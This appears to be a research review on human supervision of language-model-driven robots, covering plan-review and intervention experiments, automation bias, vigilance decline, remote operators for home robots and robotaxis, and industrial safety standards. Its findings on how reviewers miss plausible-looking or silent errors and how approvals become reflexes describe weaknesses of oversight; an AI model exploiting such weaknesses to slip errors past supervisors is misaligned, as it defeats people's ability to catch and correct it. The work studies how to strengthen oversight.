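### What the comparisons support

The next table compares the four experiments that have detailed results. For the construction study, it includes only drilling, the one task with workload scores.

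| Study and task | People | Level | Performance | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa and colleagues: collecting trash | 12 | Direct teleoperation | 2.7 of 6 items | No significant overall difference between levels |
| | | Help on request | 1.6 of 6 items | |
| | | Full autonomy | 0.0 of 6 items | |
| Erdogan and colleagues: taking apart a battery | 7 | Plan approval | 14 of 14 plans as intended | 15.0 |
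| Chen and colleagues: drilling | 10 | Direct teleoperation | 53% success | 61.7 |
| | | Semi-autonomy | 82% success | 32.9 |
| | None | Full autonomy | 96% success | Not applicable |
| *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*: office game | 50 | Five conditions, from waiting for commands to adaptive | Average scores of 197 to 220, no significant difference | Not measured |

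No level of autonomy was best for every task. Full autonomy was useless for collecting trash and excellent for drilling in good conditions, largely because the trash-collecting robot could not recover from its failures and the drilling robot rarely failed. Human involvement helped with steps that people did better than the robot, such as finding a dropped bottle or a half-hidden target, and hurt with steps they did worse, such as aligning a drill. This is good evidence for choosing the level of autonomy separately for each step, and a designer should find out whether the person or the robot does each step better before deciding where to involve the person.

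The evidence on workload is weaker. Only the construction study found a large reduction, on a single task with ten novices. The battery study's score of 15 for plan approval is not directly comparable with the 32.9 for semi-autonomous drilling, because the tasks and participants were different. Wang and colleagues also note that people's expectations of a language model can affect their workload ratings regardless of how the interaction goes.

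None of the four experiments tests the more worrying part of the finding by Onnasch and colleagues, that people cope worse with failures after relying on more automation. The trash robot failed so often that nobody could become complacent, and in the help-on-request mode it told people when it was in trouble. The autonomous drilling robot had no supervisor who could become inattentive. To test this part of the finding, researchers would need people to supervise a language-model-driven robot that works well for an hour or more and then makes a planted mistake without asking for help.

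## Experiments on how well people review plans and intervene

A person who checks a robot's plans or watches it work has to notice its mistakes and fix more than they introduce. The invented reviewer in the worked example had a 90% catch rate, but real reviewers can do far worse. In one experiment, people who could correct a software agent turned fewer than one in five of its failures into successes on two tasks that it almost never completed by itself.

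### Seeing and editing a plan

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tested how much of a robot's plan to show its user. Participants typed an instruction for a pair of robot arms, such as putting everything on the table into a box. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned it into a list of actions, and a program checked that the gripper would reach each object and that the arms would not hit anything. Each of the 35 participants worked on one of three tasks and tried it with three versions of the interface, in varying order, with up to ten minutes of planning each time:

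- With no plan shown, they could change the robot's behaviour only by rewording the instruction.
- With the plan shown, they also saw the list of main actions, with the arm and object for each.
- With the editable plan, they could open each action to see the movements inside it, step through them, reorder them and change details such as where the arm would put a cup down.

All three versions let people watch the plan in a physics simulation before they ran it on the real arms.

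Participants felt more in control with the editable plan than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and found the robot easier to understand (4.77 against 4.34 out of seven). A read-only plan did not significantly change either rating. But the editable plan took more work, with an average NASA-TLX workload score of 37.9, compared with 29.9 for the read-only plan. Participants also revised their plans more often (6.9 times on average against 3.8) and ran more simulations (7.6 against 4.3). Task success did not differ significantly between the three versions.

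Editing therefore took effort and gave people a feeling of control, but didn't measurably improve the results. This may be because the simulation gave people a good check even in the version with no plan, since they could see a simulated cup miss the box whether or not they could read the plan. The experiment also didn't measure what share of errors people catch, because participants were trying to build a working plan and nobody had planted errors for them to find.

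The extra workload was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks. The robot's camera usually supplied the right positions for that task, so the editable plan gave people more to read and little to fix. One participant called the editing features unnecessary for this reason. The other tasks were setting a table, where a cup had to be within 10 centimetres of the right spot, and pouring the contents of two cups into a bowl. Editing could offset some of the extra effort on these tasks, since several people found it easier to enter a position than to describe it in words. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because only about a dozen people did each task and the experiment could easily have missed an increase in workload on the harder ones. It would still make sense for a designer to show a short plan first and let the user open the details when something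 looks wrong.

Six participants also complained that similar instructions produced different plans. Someone who approves a plan has therefore not approved whatever the robot later plans from the same instruction.

### Mistakes that look reasonable

To judge a plan, a reviewer needs to know what the robot can do. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, built software that turns a robot's map of a room into a simulation, and asked 93 people to predict whether various plans would succeed. Everyone saw a picture of the scene and a video of either the simulated run or the robot's raw three-dimensional map. Some plans failed because the robot could not carry out one of the steps. In the others, it could carry out every step, but the result might still be wrong.

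Watching the simulation improved people's predictions by up to 18% on average when a plan had an impossible step, but the improvement was not significant when a plan ran to the end.

One of the impossible plans was for putting a mug in a fridge. The robot was to pick up the mug and then open the door, as most people would, but it had only one arm and could not open the door while holding the mug. Participants knew about the single arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people still interpret a phrase like "pick up" in terms of their own two hands. Another plan had the robot pick up every block in a tower before putting any down, and a third had a short robot place a traffic cone on top of a dumpster.

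Language models seem to make the same mistake. When the researchers asked models to plan how a one-armed robot should put a pepper in a closed cooler, the early plans mostly failed because a step was impossible, even though the prompt specified one arm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the models learned this mistake from human writing. If so, human reviewers and the models tend to miss the same errors, and human review will catch fewer of them than a designer would expect from two independent checks.

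The 18% probably overstates how much watching a simulation helps human judgement, because the simulator can display an error message when a step is impossible. A program that can produce that message can also reject the plan without asking anyone. The researchers tried this by sending the planner the simulator's messages and comments from a second language model. GPT-5's success rate rose from 24% to 88% with up to five rounds of feedback, excluding a test scene with a bomb in which the robot was not supposed to succeed. Automating these checks would give people more time to judge whether the outcome is the one they want, but the simulation did not significantly help them make that judgement.

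He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured how much people improve an agent's work when they can correct it. The agent was software built on OpenAI's old GPT-3.5-turbo model, and it handled everyday tasks such as booking flights in a simulated environment. It wrote a plan, then turned each step into one action. The 248 participants were in four groups. One group could change nothing, one could edit the plan, one could correct each action as it came up, and one could do both. For a robot, editing the plan corresponds to plan approval, and correcting each action corresponds to step approval. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. The table shows how often the final result was right.

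| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edits plan | Checks actions | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
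| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people in both stages raised the average by only two percentage points, which was not significant. It also took longer than planned, so the researchers paid this group for 40 minutes instead of 30. People who were more involved reported a higher mental load and less confidence in the outcome.

The averages hide some clear effects on individual tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them and always failed. People who edited the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and a few did. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who checked its actions could correct that. They raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, correcting about 18% of the failures. In the alarm task, the agent was already nearly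 always right, and people who edited the plan increased the failure rate from 5% to 25%.

People were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, people trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work, as the credit card plan usually did. But the currency plan could not work as written, and between 80% and 89% of people in these groups trusted it. Its steps were clear and covered everything the user had asked for. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that the agent performs only one action per step, much as a reviewer of the fridge plan had to remember that the robot had only one arm.

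Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that those checks did not detect. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence that did. A kitchen robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave makes a similar silent error, because unlike a dropped bowl, it causes no visible problem until someone starts the microwave.

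### Stepping in while the robot works

People who supervise a moving robot also rely on visible signs of trouble to decide when to intervene. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots, as they supervised a simulated robot arm that was still learning three manipulation tasks. The participants tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest movement had little to do with when they did so.

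The researchers then compared each correction with what the robot would have done at that moment. They estimated how close each action would bring the robot to finishing, using a reference system they had trained on each task. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is hardly better than chance. Of whole takeovers, rather than single actions, 30.1% left the robot further from its goal than before.

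These figures make the human corrections look somewhat worse than they were. The reference system had learned its own way of doing each task, so it could give a low score to someone who grasped an object from the other side, even if that would also have worked. The participants also steered with a simplified controller that could not rotate the gripper. And a poor movement during a correction doesn't matter much if the person still completes the task. But the results contradict the assumption, common in robot training, that a human correction is close to the best action. Teegavarapu and colleagues got better results by treating corrections as hints about what to try. In one of their real tasks, a two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials. It never succeeded when trained with a method that relied more on copying the corrections.

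Experience affects both when people intervene and how well they do it. In Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics or AI, and 5 experts watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot navigated using conventional software, not a language model. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's run in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Afterwards, the researchers simulated what the robot would have done with each waypoint.

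Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experts and the middle group, usually at the first clear sign of trouble, such as the robot standing still near a wall. The more experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more ground after an intervention by an expert or someone in the middle group than it did alone, but not after an intervention by a novice. In one tunnel, novices and the middle group sent it into a narrow passage without recognising that it could get stuck.

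In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any of the three groups. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored. Few people noticed and corrected this. People could intervene only once per run, which probably made human help look worse here, since anyone who stepped in early could not intervene again. This rule also penalised novices in general, who might have learned from seeing a bad waypoint fail.

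Participants' confidence did not indicate who should be in charge. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and the middle group 4.2. If owners can override a home robot whenever they feel confident, some overrides will make things worse. Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. That preference fits help on request better than supervised autonomy, provided the robot can tell when it needs help.

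### Automation bias

People also tend to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. This leads them to overlook problems that the system has not flagged and to follow its advice when it is wrong. A kitchen supervisor would make the first kind of error by assuming that the bowl is safe because the robot didn't ask about it, and the second by approving a plan that names the metal bowl, because the robot usually gets these things right.

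A low catch rate alone does not prove automation bias, since a reviewer may not know the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, describes a more careful measure. The experimenter first records a person's own judgement, then shows them the system's output, and counts how often a correct judgement changes to match a wrong output. None of the robot experiments above did this, so they cannot show whether reviewers who missed errors deferred to the system or did not know the right answer.

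In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when correcting took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. For robots, this is a reason to make rejecting a step as easy as approving it. An interface that requires one click to approve but a typed explanation to reject encourages people to approve.

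The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and studies that found the bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. He and colleagues also recruited their participants online, and paid a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. A trained operator who is responsible for a real robot may therefore review its plans more carefully than these participants did. This is less reassuring for home robots, whose owners are untrained and may well be in a hurry.

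### Attention during long watches

Even a careful expert has trouble watching for something that rarely happens. In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, participants watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention high for that long.

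*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found a reliable decline in detections after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone interruption or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced it.

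Psychologists still disagree about why observers come to miss more signals. Observers may become less able to tell a real signal from a harmless event, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure about. They may also daydream or glance away for a while. The cause matters to a designer because a supervisor who has become reluctant will catch fewer errors but will also stop fewer correct actions. *Beyond detection rate* therefore argues against judging observers by detections alone. A test of robot supervisors should likewise count both missed errors and needless stops.

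The rarity of errors also affects what share of them people catch. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people looked at rows of six disks and reported any row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total, depending on the condition, and people detected a smaller share of them when they were rarer. The formula for residual errors treats the robot's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate as separate quantities, but this result suggests that they are linked. As a robot improves, its supervisor may miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

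Short laboratory sessions are poorly suited to measuring how well people catch rare errors. Suppose a robot does one task a minute and gets 1% of them wrong. Its supervisor will see an error about once every 100 minutes, whereas some classic vigilance experiments presented about 30 signals an hour. In a 50-minute session, about as long as each participant spent on SHRIMP, there is a 60% chance that the robot would make no mistakes. The supervisor would have to watch for about 33 hours to see 20 errors. Experimenters avoid this problem by making errors frequent, as He and colleagues did with flawed plans in half of their tasks. But people who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious, so they may catch a larger share of errors than someone who has watched a robot work perfectly for days.

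Long periods without trouble can also leave people less able to handle it when it comes. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 1983 paper, *Ironies of automation*, which argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest job, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need for it. Something similar seems to be happening to programmers who review the work of AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites reports that they become less familiar with the code and struggle to find and fix even simple problems. A robot's supervisor could likewise become less familiar with the robot's surroundings, and then have to take over an arm they had not steered for weeks.

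### What a better display can repair

Some of these failures come from missing information that a better display can supply. The fridge plan would be easier to judge if the list of steps included "right hand: holding mug, no free hand" when the robot tries to open the door. A simulation can show that a cup will miss the box. According to *Attune* (2026), poor interfaces also increase a remote operator's workload and draw attention to the wrong things. Hasegawa and colleagues, whose operator made two robots collide while trying to help, plan to add a more immersive display that gives a better sense of the robots' surroundings.

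A display built from the robot's own data repeats the robot's mistakes. To test a dangerous request, Gauthier and colleagues changed the label of a plastic toy in the robot's map to "bomb". Their simulation and the language model that judged the plans then treated the toy as a bomb. A reviewer therefore still needs to look at an ordinary camera image alongside the simulation.

A display also cannot replace skill. Everyone in the tunnel experiment used the same screen, and the experts still placed better waypoints. Practice would help, and so would limiting what inexperienced people can do. For example, a home robot could let anyone stop it, since stopping is usually safe, but ask for confirmation before following a steering command into a place where it predicts it will get stuck.

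Requiring people to press a button does not keep them attentive either. Railways have long used devices that require the driver to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers learn to respond automatically, and can operate the device correctly even when they are no longer properly aware of their situation. Approving a robot's steps could easily become the same kind of reflex if nearly every step is fine, and the logged approvals would then show only that someone was present.

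Mackworth's results are a reason to change the supervisor's job as well as the screen. Supervisors could work short shifts with regular breaks. An operator of several robots could also mix simulated errors into the work and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they missed. This would give supervisors feedback, make errors less rare, and show what share they catch over time. The simulated errors would have to appear only on the supervisor's screen, so that a missed one never reaches a real robot. They should also include silent errors like the metal bowl. These measures are harder to arrange at home, where the supervisor is usually the robot's owner and wants to spend the time on other things.

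## What deployed robots show about remote supervision

Some manufacturers plan to have their own staff help home robots over the internet, so that owners don't have to supervise them. Robots and vehicles already in use give some idea of how this help works outside a laboratory, although most of the figures come from the companies that run them.

### NEO, a home robot with remote operators

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking pre-orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, as Merritt reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the robot uses a vision-language model called Redwood AI to learn and perform chores, and a large language model for conversation.

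1X says its NEO robot "works autonomously by default". If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee helps remotely. 1X says this employee guides the robot or supervises its actions, while BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the employee takes over and operates it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that when the Wall Street Journal tried NEO at its launch, an operator in another room was steering it with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. Direct teleoperation like this occupies one person per robot for the whole session, whereas supervised autonomy might let one person watch several robots.

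It is less clear what NEO can do alone. The Robot Report said it would be able to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, but Notebookcheck found that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also wrote that 1X hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". In January, 1X (2026) announced a new model that it said could turn any request into something NEO can do. In November, the product page still offered Expert Mode for unfamiliar chores.

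Expert Mode differs from help on request because the owner, rather than the robot, decides before a chore begins that NEO needs a human operator. An operator booked for the afternoon's laundry cannot stop NEO if it picks up the metal bowl during another chore that it supposedly knows.

Neither the product page nor 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), an update on production, gives a figure for how often operators step in. That figure greatly affects how many operators 1X needs. 1X reported booking out its first year's capacity of 10,000 robots in five days. If each robot needed an hour of teleoperation a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators, each steering for eight hours a day without a pause. At five minutes per robot, it would need about 104.

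Deliveries to customers remain unconfirmed as of early December 2026. In April, 1X promised that some buyers would get their robots in 2026 and others later, and said it was prioritizing its own employees, who were testing NEO at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported a plan to reach the first private customers by the end of the year. In early November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". If 1X published an intervention rate now, it would probably describe employees' homes, and employees may be more patient than customers and better at giving the robot instructions it can follow.

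### Autonomy labels in videos

Until customers have these robots, most people will judge them by the manufacturers' videos. In October 2026, Token Runner, a small website about AI, checked ten videos from six manufacturers for labels indicating whether the robot was acting autonomously. The three videos from Figure claimed autonomy, one from AGIBOT had partial labels, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had none. Token Runner could not check the one from 1X. None of the labels it found identified a moment when a person was steering the robot.

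A missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering, and the labels are the manufacturers' own claims. They can also be easy to miss. 1X's post of the NEO launch video had 69 million impressions and no label in its text. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that the video itself marked two scenes as autonomous, opening the door and putting away dishes. Viewers had to infer that a person might be steering in the others. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a WIRED interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

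The word "autonomous" is too vague, even when companies use it honestly. A more useful label would include who chose the steps, who controlled the movements and whether anyone could intervene. It would also include the number of attempts, because a video of a flawless run may show the tenth try.

### Humanoids in workplaces

Such figures should be easier to collect in factories and warehouses, but few humanoids work there yet. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses, went public in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) counts nine facilities with commitments to use Agility's robots, but only one customer-confirmed deployment, and three robots at Agility's main customer. The same article cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few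 thousand were working. These counts don't include hours worked or how often staff had to help.

According to Token Runner, Figure reported that its robot succeeded in 56% of attempts across 30 homes the robot had never seen. The company ran these tests itself, and they did not cover workplaces. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. That rule is sensible because counting rescued attempts as successes would hide the robot's need for a supervisor. But the 44% that failed includes both attempts stopped for safety and attempts that simply went wrong. Someone deciding whether the robot needs watching would want to know how many were stopped for safety.

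### Advising a vehicle and steering it

Driverless taxis are not driven by language models in the sense used here, but their operators have much more experience of remote help and have disclosed more about it. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities at the end of 2025. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that run driverless cars or trucks. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their answers and is openly critical of the industry.

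Most of these companies' remote staff advise the vehicle rather than drive it. When the driving software is uncertain how to proceed, the vehicle slows or stops and sends a question. A person looks at the scene and answers, and the software determines whether and how to act on the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor vehicles, so they help on request. May Mobility, whose letter the senator's office released with Aurora's, also has its staff approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal limits. The vehicle proposes the manoeuvre and the person accepts it, much as in step approval.

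A person who steers a robot remotely is part of its control loop. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The closest Waymo comes to this is letting some of its US staff prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

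A slow connection can do more harm when a person drives the car remotely than when they only advise its software. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 miles per hour moves 1.3 metres in that time, so a remote driver sees an obstacle 1.3 metres further away than it really is, and the command to brake takes time to travel back. When the person only gives advice, the software keeps braking and steering while it waits for an answer. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. These delays are short compared with the time a person needs to read a question and look at the scene.

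For advice, the total time from question to answer matters more, including any wait for a free agent. Markey asked the companies for this figure, but his report gives only the connection delay. Vehicles therefore need a safe way to manage without an answer. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose question goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without help.

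A home robot needs a safe way to stop, like a car pulling over, and the right way depends on what the robot is doing. A robot holding a towel can stand still, but one holding a pan of hot oil should put the pan down first. NEO needs this fallback during teleoperated sessions more than Waymo's cars do, because a dropped connection would leave no one controlling its arms.

### How much attention the vehicles need

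All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. May Mobility said it refused because its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and because companies don't measure the rate in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Both points are true, but a company could deal with them by publishing the rate with a date and a definition.

Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the average human attention each ride receives. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging, so this ratio isn't the same as fan-out. Staff time per ride is a better measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, so the average is about 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time agents spend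 waiting for a question.

That is a small review burden compared with a taxi driver's, but it doesn't show how often the vehicles request help. If the agents are busy half the time and a typical request takes 30 seconds, vehicles request help nearly twice per ride, which would suggest that they constantly need minor confirmations. If a typical request takes three minutes, they request help about once every three or four rides, which would suggest that they seldom get stuck but are hard to rescue.

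Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks, fatigue training and limits on personal devices. Shifts this long would be unsuitable for someone watching a screen for rare errors, because attention declines quickly in vigilance experiments. Answering requests should be easier to sustain, because the truck alerts staff when it needs help. But they are still likely to judge an unusual road closure less well in the twelfth hour of a night shift.

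### A wrong answer about a school bus

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the agent answered "No". The car then illegally passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

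The car had behaved correctly until the agent's answer caused it to make an error. Ren and colleagues left the risk of a wrong human answer out of their kitchen tests.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this safeguard is weakest when a vehicle needs help. The software can reject an instruction to drive into a wall that its sensors clearly detect. But it asked about the bus because it could not tell whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. A kitchen robot that asks whether a bowl is safe for the microwave would be in the same position.

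This agent was in Michigan, which weakens the suggestion in Markey's report that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection, two of the report's main concerns about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A better remedy might be for the software to act on a "Yes" at once but require a second agent to confirm a "No", because waiting behind a bus for another minute does little harm, while passing it could kill a child.

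Remote advice was only part of the problem. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

### What fleets add to experiments

The school bus case came to light because Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. It takes 30,000 attempts to show that dangerous events are rarer than 1 in 10,000. A robotics laboratory might need years to make that many attempts, but Waymo completes that many rides in about half a day. The rides count as evidence only if someone reliably records every dangerous event, and outsiders depend on the company or a regulator to do so.

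Large fleets also run into situations that experimenters might not think to test. For example, *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the car door. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a student, who reported minor injuries, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A plan for supervising home robots should likewise include someone who can call an ambulance, even if the robots never ask for help with a chore.

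Fleet data are much weaker evidence about whether remote help makes the vehicles safer, because no company has an otherwise identical fleet without it. Comparing rides with and without a help request wouldn't show this either. Vehicles request help in harder situations, so those rides could go worse even if every answer were perfect. The software also changes often, so a figure from February may not describe the vehicles on the road in December.

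Companies also choose what to disclose. Markey asked each one to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora replied that its staff only give advice and do not operate the trucks. This doesn't answer the question, because the agent in the school bus case also only gave advice.

To estimate how often remote advice is wrong, a company could send a sample of saved requests to a second agent and have a specialist review every disagreement. The second agent's answers would not reach the vehicle, so the test would put no one at risk. This first estimate would miss mistakes that both agents make.

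### What a remote operator can see

Remote help at home raises a privacy problem that taxis largely avoid, because the camera is inside someone's house. During a NEO session, the 1X employee can see and hear everything the robot sees and hears, according to BGR. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can use an app to choose when operators may take control, mark rooms the robot must not enter under remote control, and blur people's faces. According to the Jerusalem Post, no operator can take over without the owner's approval, though Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

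1X also wants the recordings as training data, and Børnich has argued that the company can't improve the product without them. In an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises that it won't sell the data and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. An owner who opts out may still need an operator for the laundry, so owners should be asked separately whether an operator may see them and whether they may be recorded for training.

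The contract terms available to buyers when they ordered do not settle any of this. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) offer only a place on a waiting list and defer the terms of sale until purchase. They require consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), but the October 2025 version covers the website and orders, not video from the robot or sessions with operators. Guests and children may also appear on camera, though they do not sign any terms.

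Privacy can conflict with safety in remote supervision. An operator steering a robot has to see where people are, so blurring a face is reasonable, but hiding a whole person could cause a collision. A reviewer who receives only a written plan learns little about the home, but also can't see that the bowl is metal. Help on request is a compromise, because the robot could send one picture of the two bowls with its question and keep the rest of the kitchen private.

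A company can count remote sessions without collecting pictures of anyone's home, so privacy is not a good reason to withhold intervention rates. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the company collects data on operating time, falls and collisions from its four-legged robot, but no images or audio unless the customer chooses to send them. 1X could similarly report the number and length of its operator sessions without including images or audio.

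## What industrial robot safety standards require

Factories usually keep workers safe by limiting how fast a robot moves, how hard it can press and where it can go, and they follow published standards to set those limits. They rarely rely on someone watching the robot. The limits apply whatever plan the software produces, but they prevent only some of the ways a robot driven by a language model can hurt people.

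### Where the standards come from

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies whose expert committees write standards by consensus. The group that revised its industrial robot standard has 160 members, mostly from industry, including robot makers, the integrators who install robots, and companies that use them (Nelson Shea, *Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025). Nelson Shea led the group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. The revision took nearly eight years (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

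Industrial robot safety standards record what experienced engineers agree is good practice. ISO says it based the principles of ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety, on knowledge of how people design and use machines and of past accidents. For a few questions, the committees that write the standards also had measurements, such as how hard something can press on a hand before it hurts. This is good evidence about physical hazards, but none of it comes from trials that compare levels of autonomy, so it does not help a designer choose between, say, step approval and supervised autonomy. Most committee members work for companies that have to meet the requirements, so a standard is better read as an agreed minimum than as the safest possible design.

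The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, applies to workplaces where the public is not allowed and the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household products, among other uses (ISO, 2025). Its rules therefore do not apply to a kitchen robot, but the kitchen examples below use its methods.

### Safer design first, instructions last

ISO 12100 gives designers three ways to reduce a risk, in a fixed order:

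1. Change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, for example by making the arm lighter or rounding its edges.
2. Add safeguards, such as a fence or a scanner that stops the robot when someone comes near.
3. Tell people about the risk that remains, through warnings, instructions and training.

Designers may not skip or reorder these steps, according to *ISO 12100:2010*, an online guide to the standard. After each change, they must also check whether it has created a new hazard.

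Relying on an attentive person belongs mostly to the third step. "Watch the robot and stop it if it picks up the metal bowl" is an instruction, however good the screen used for watching. Under ISO 12100, the designer would first ask whether the owner could remove the hazard by keeping only microwave-safe bowls within the robot's reach. The next option would be a metal detector that stops the microwave from starting. Supervision would come last, for any remaining risk. People's attention declines during long watches, which supports this order.

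Step approval is harder to classify. It keeps the robot still until someone presses a button, as a safeguard might, but it protects people only if that person notices the mistake. The IEC, which sets electrical standards, has published a guide for standards committees on safety measures in which people and machines reduce a risk together (IEC, 2026). The guide supplements the second step in particular. Because it only advises committees, it doesn't yet allow a robot maker to count a supervisor as a safeguard.

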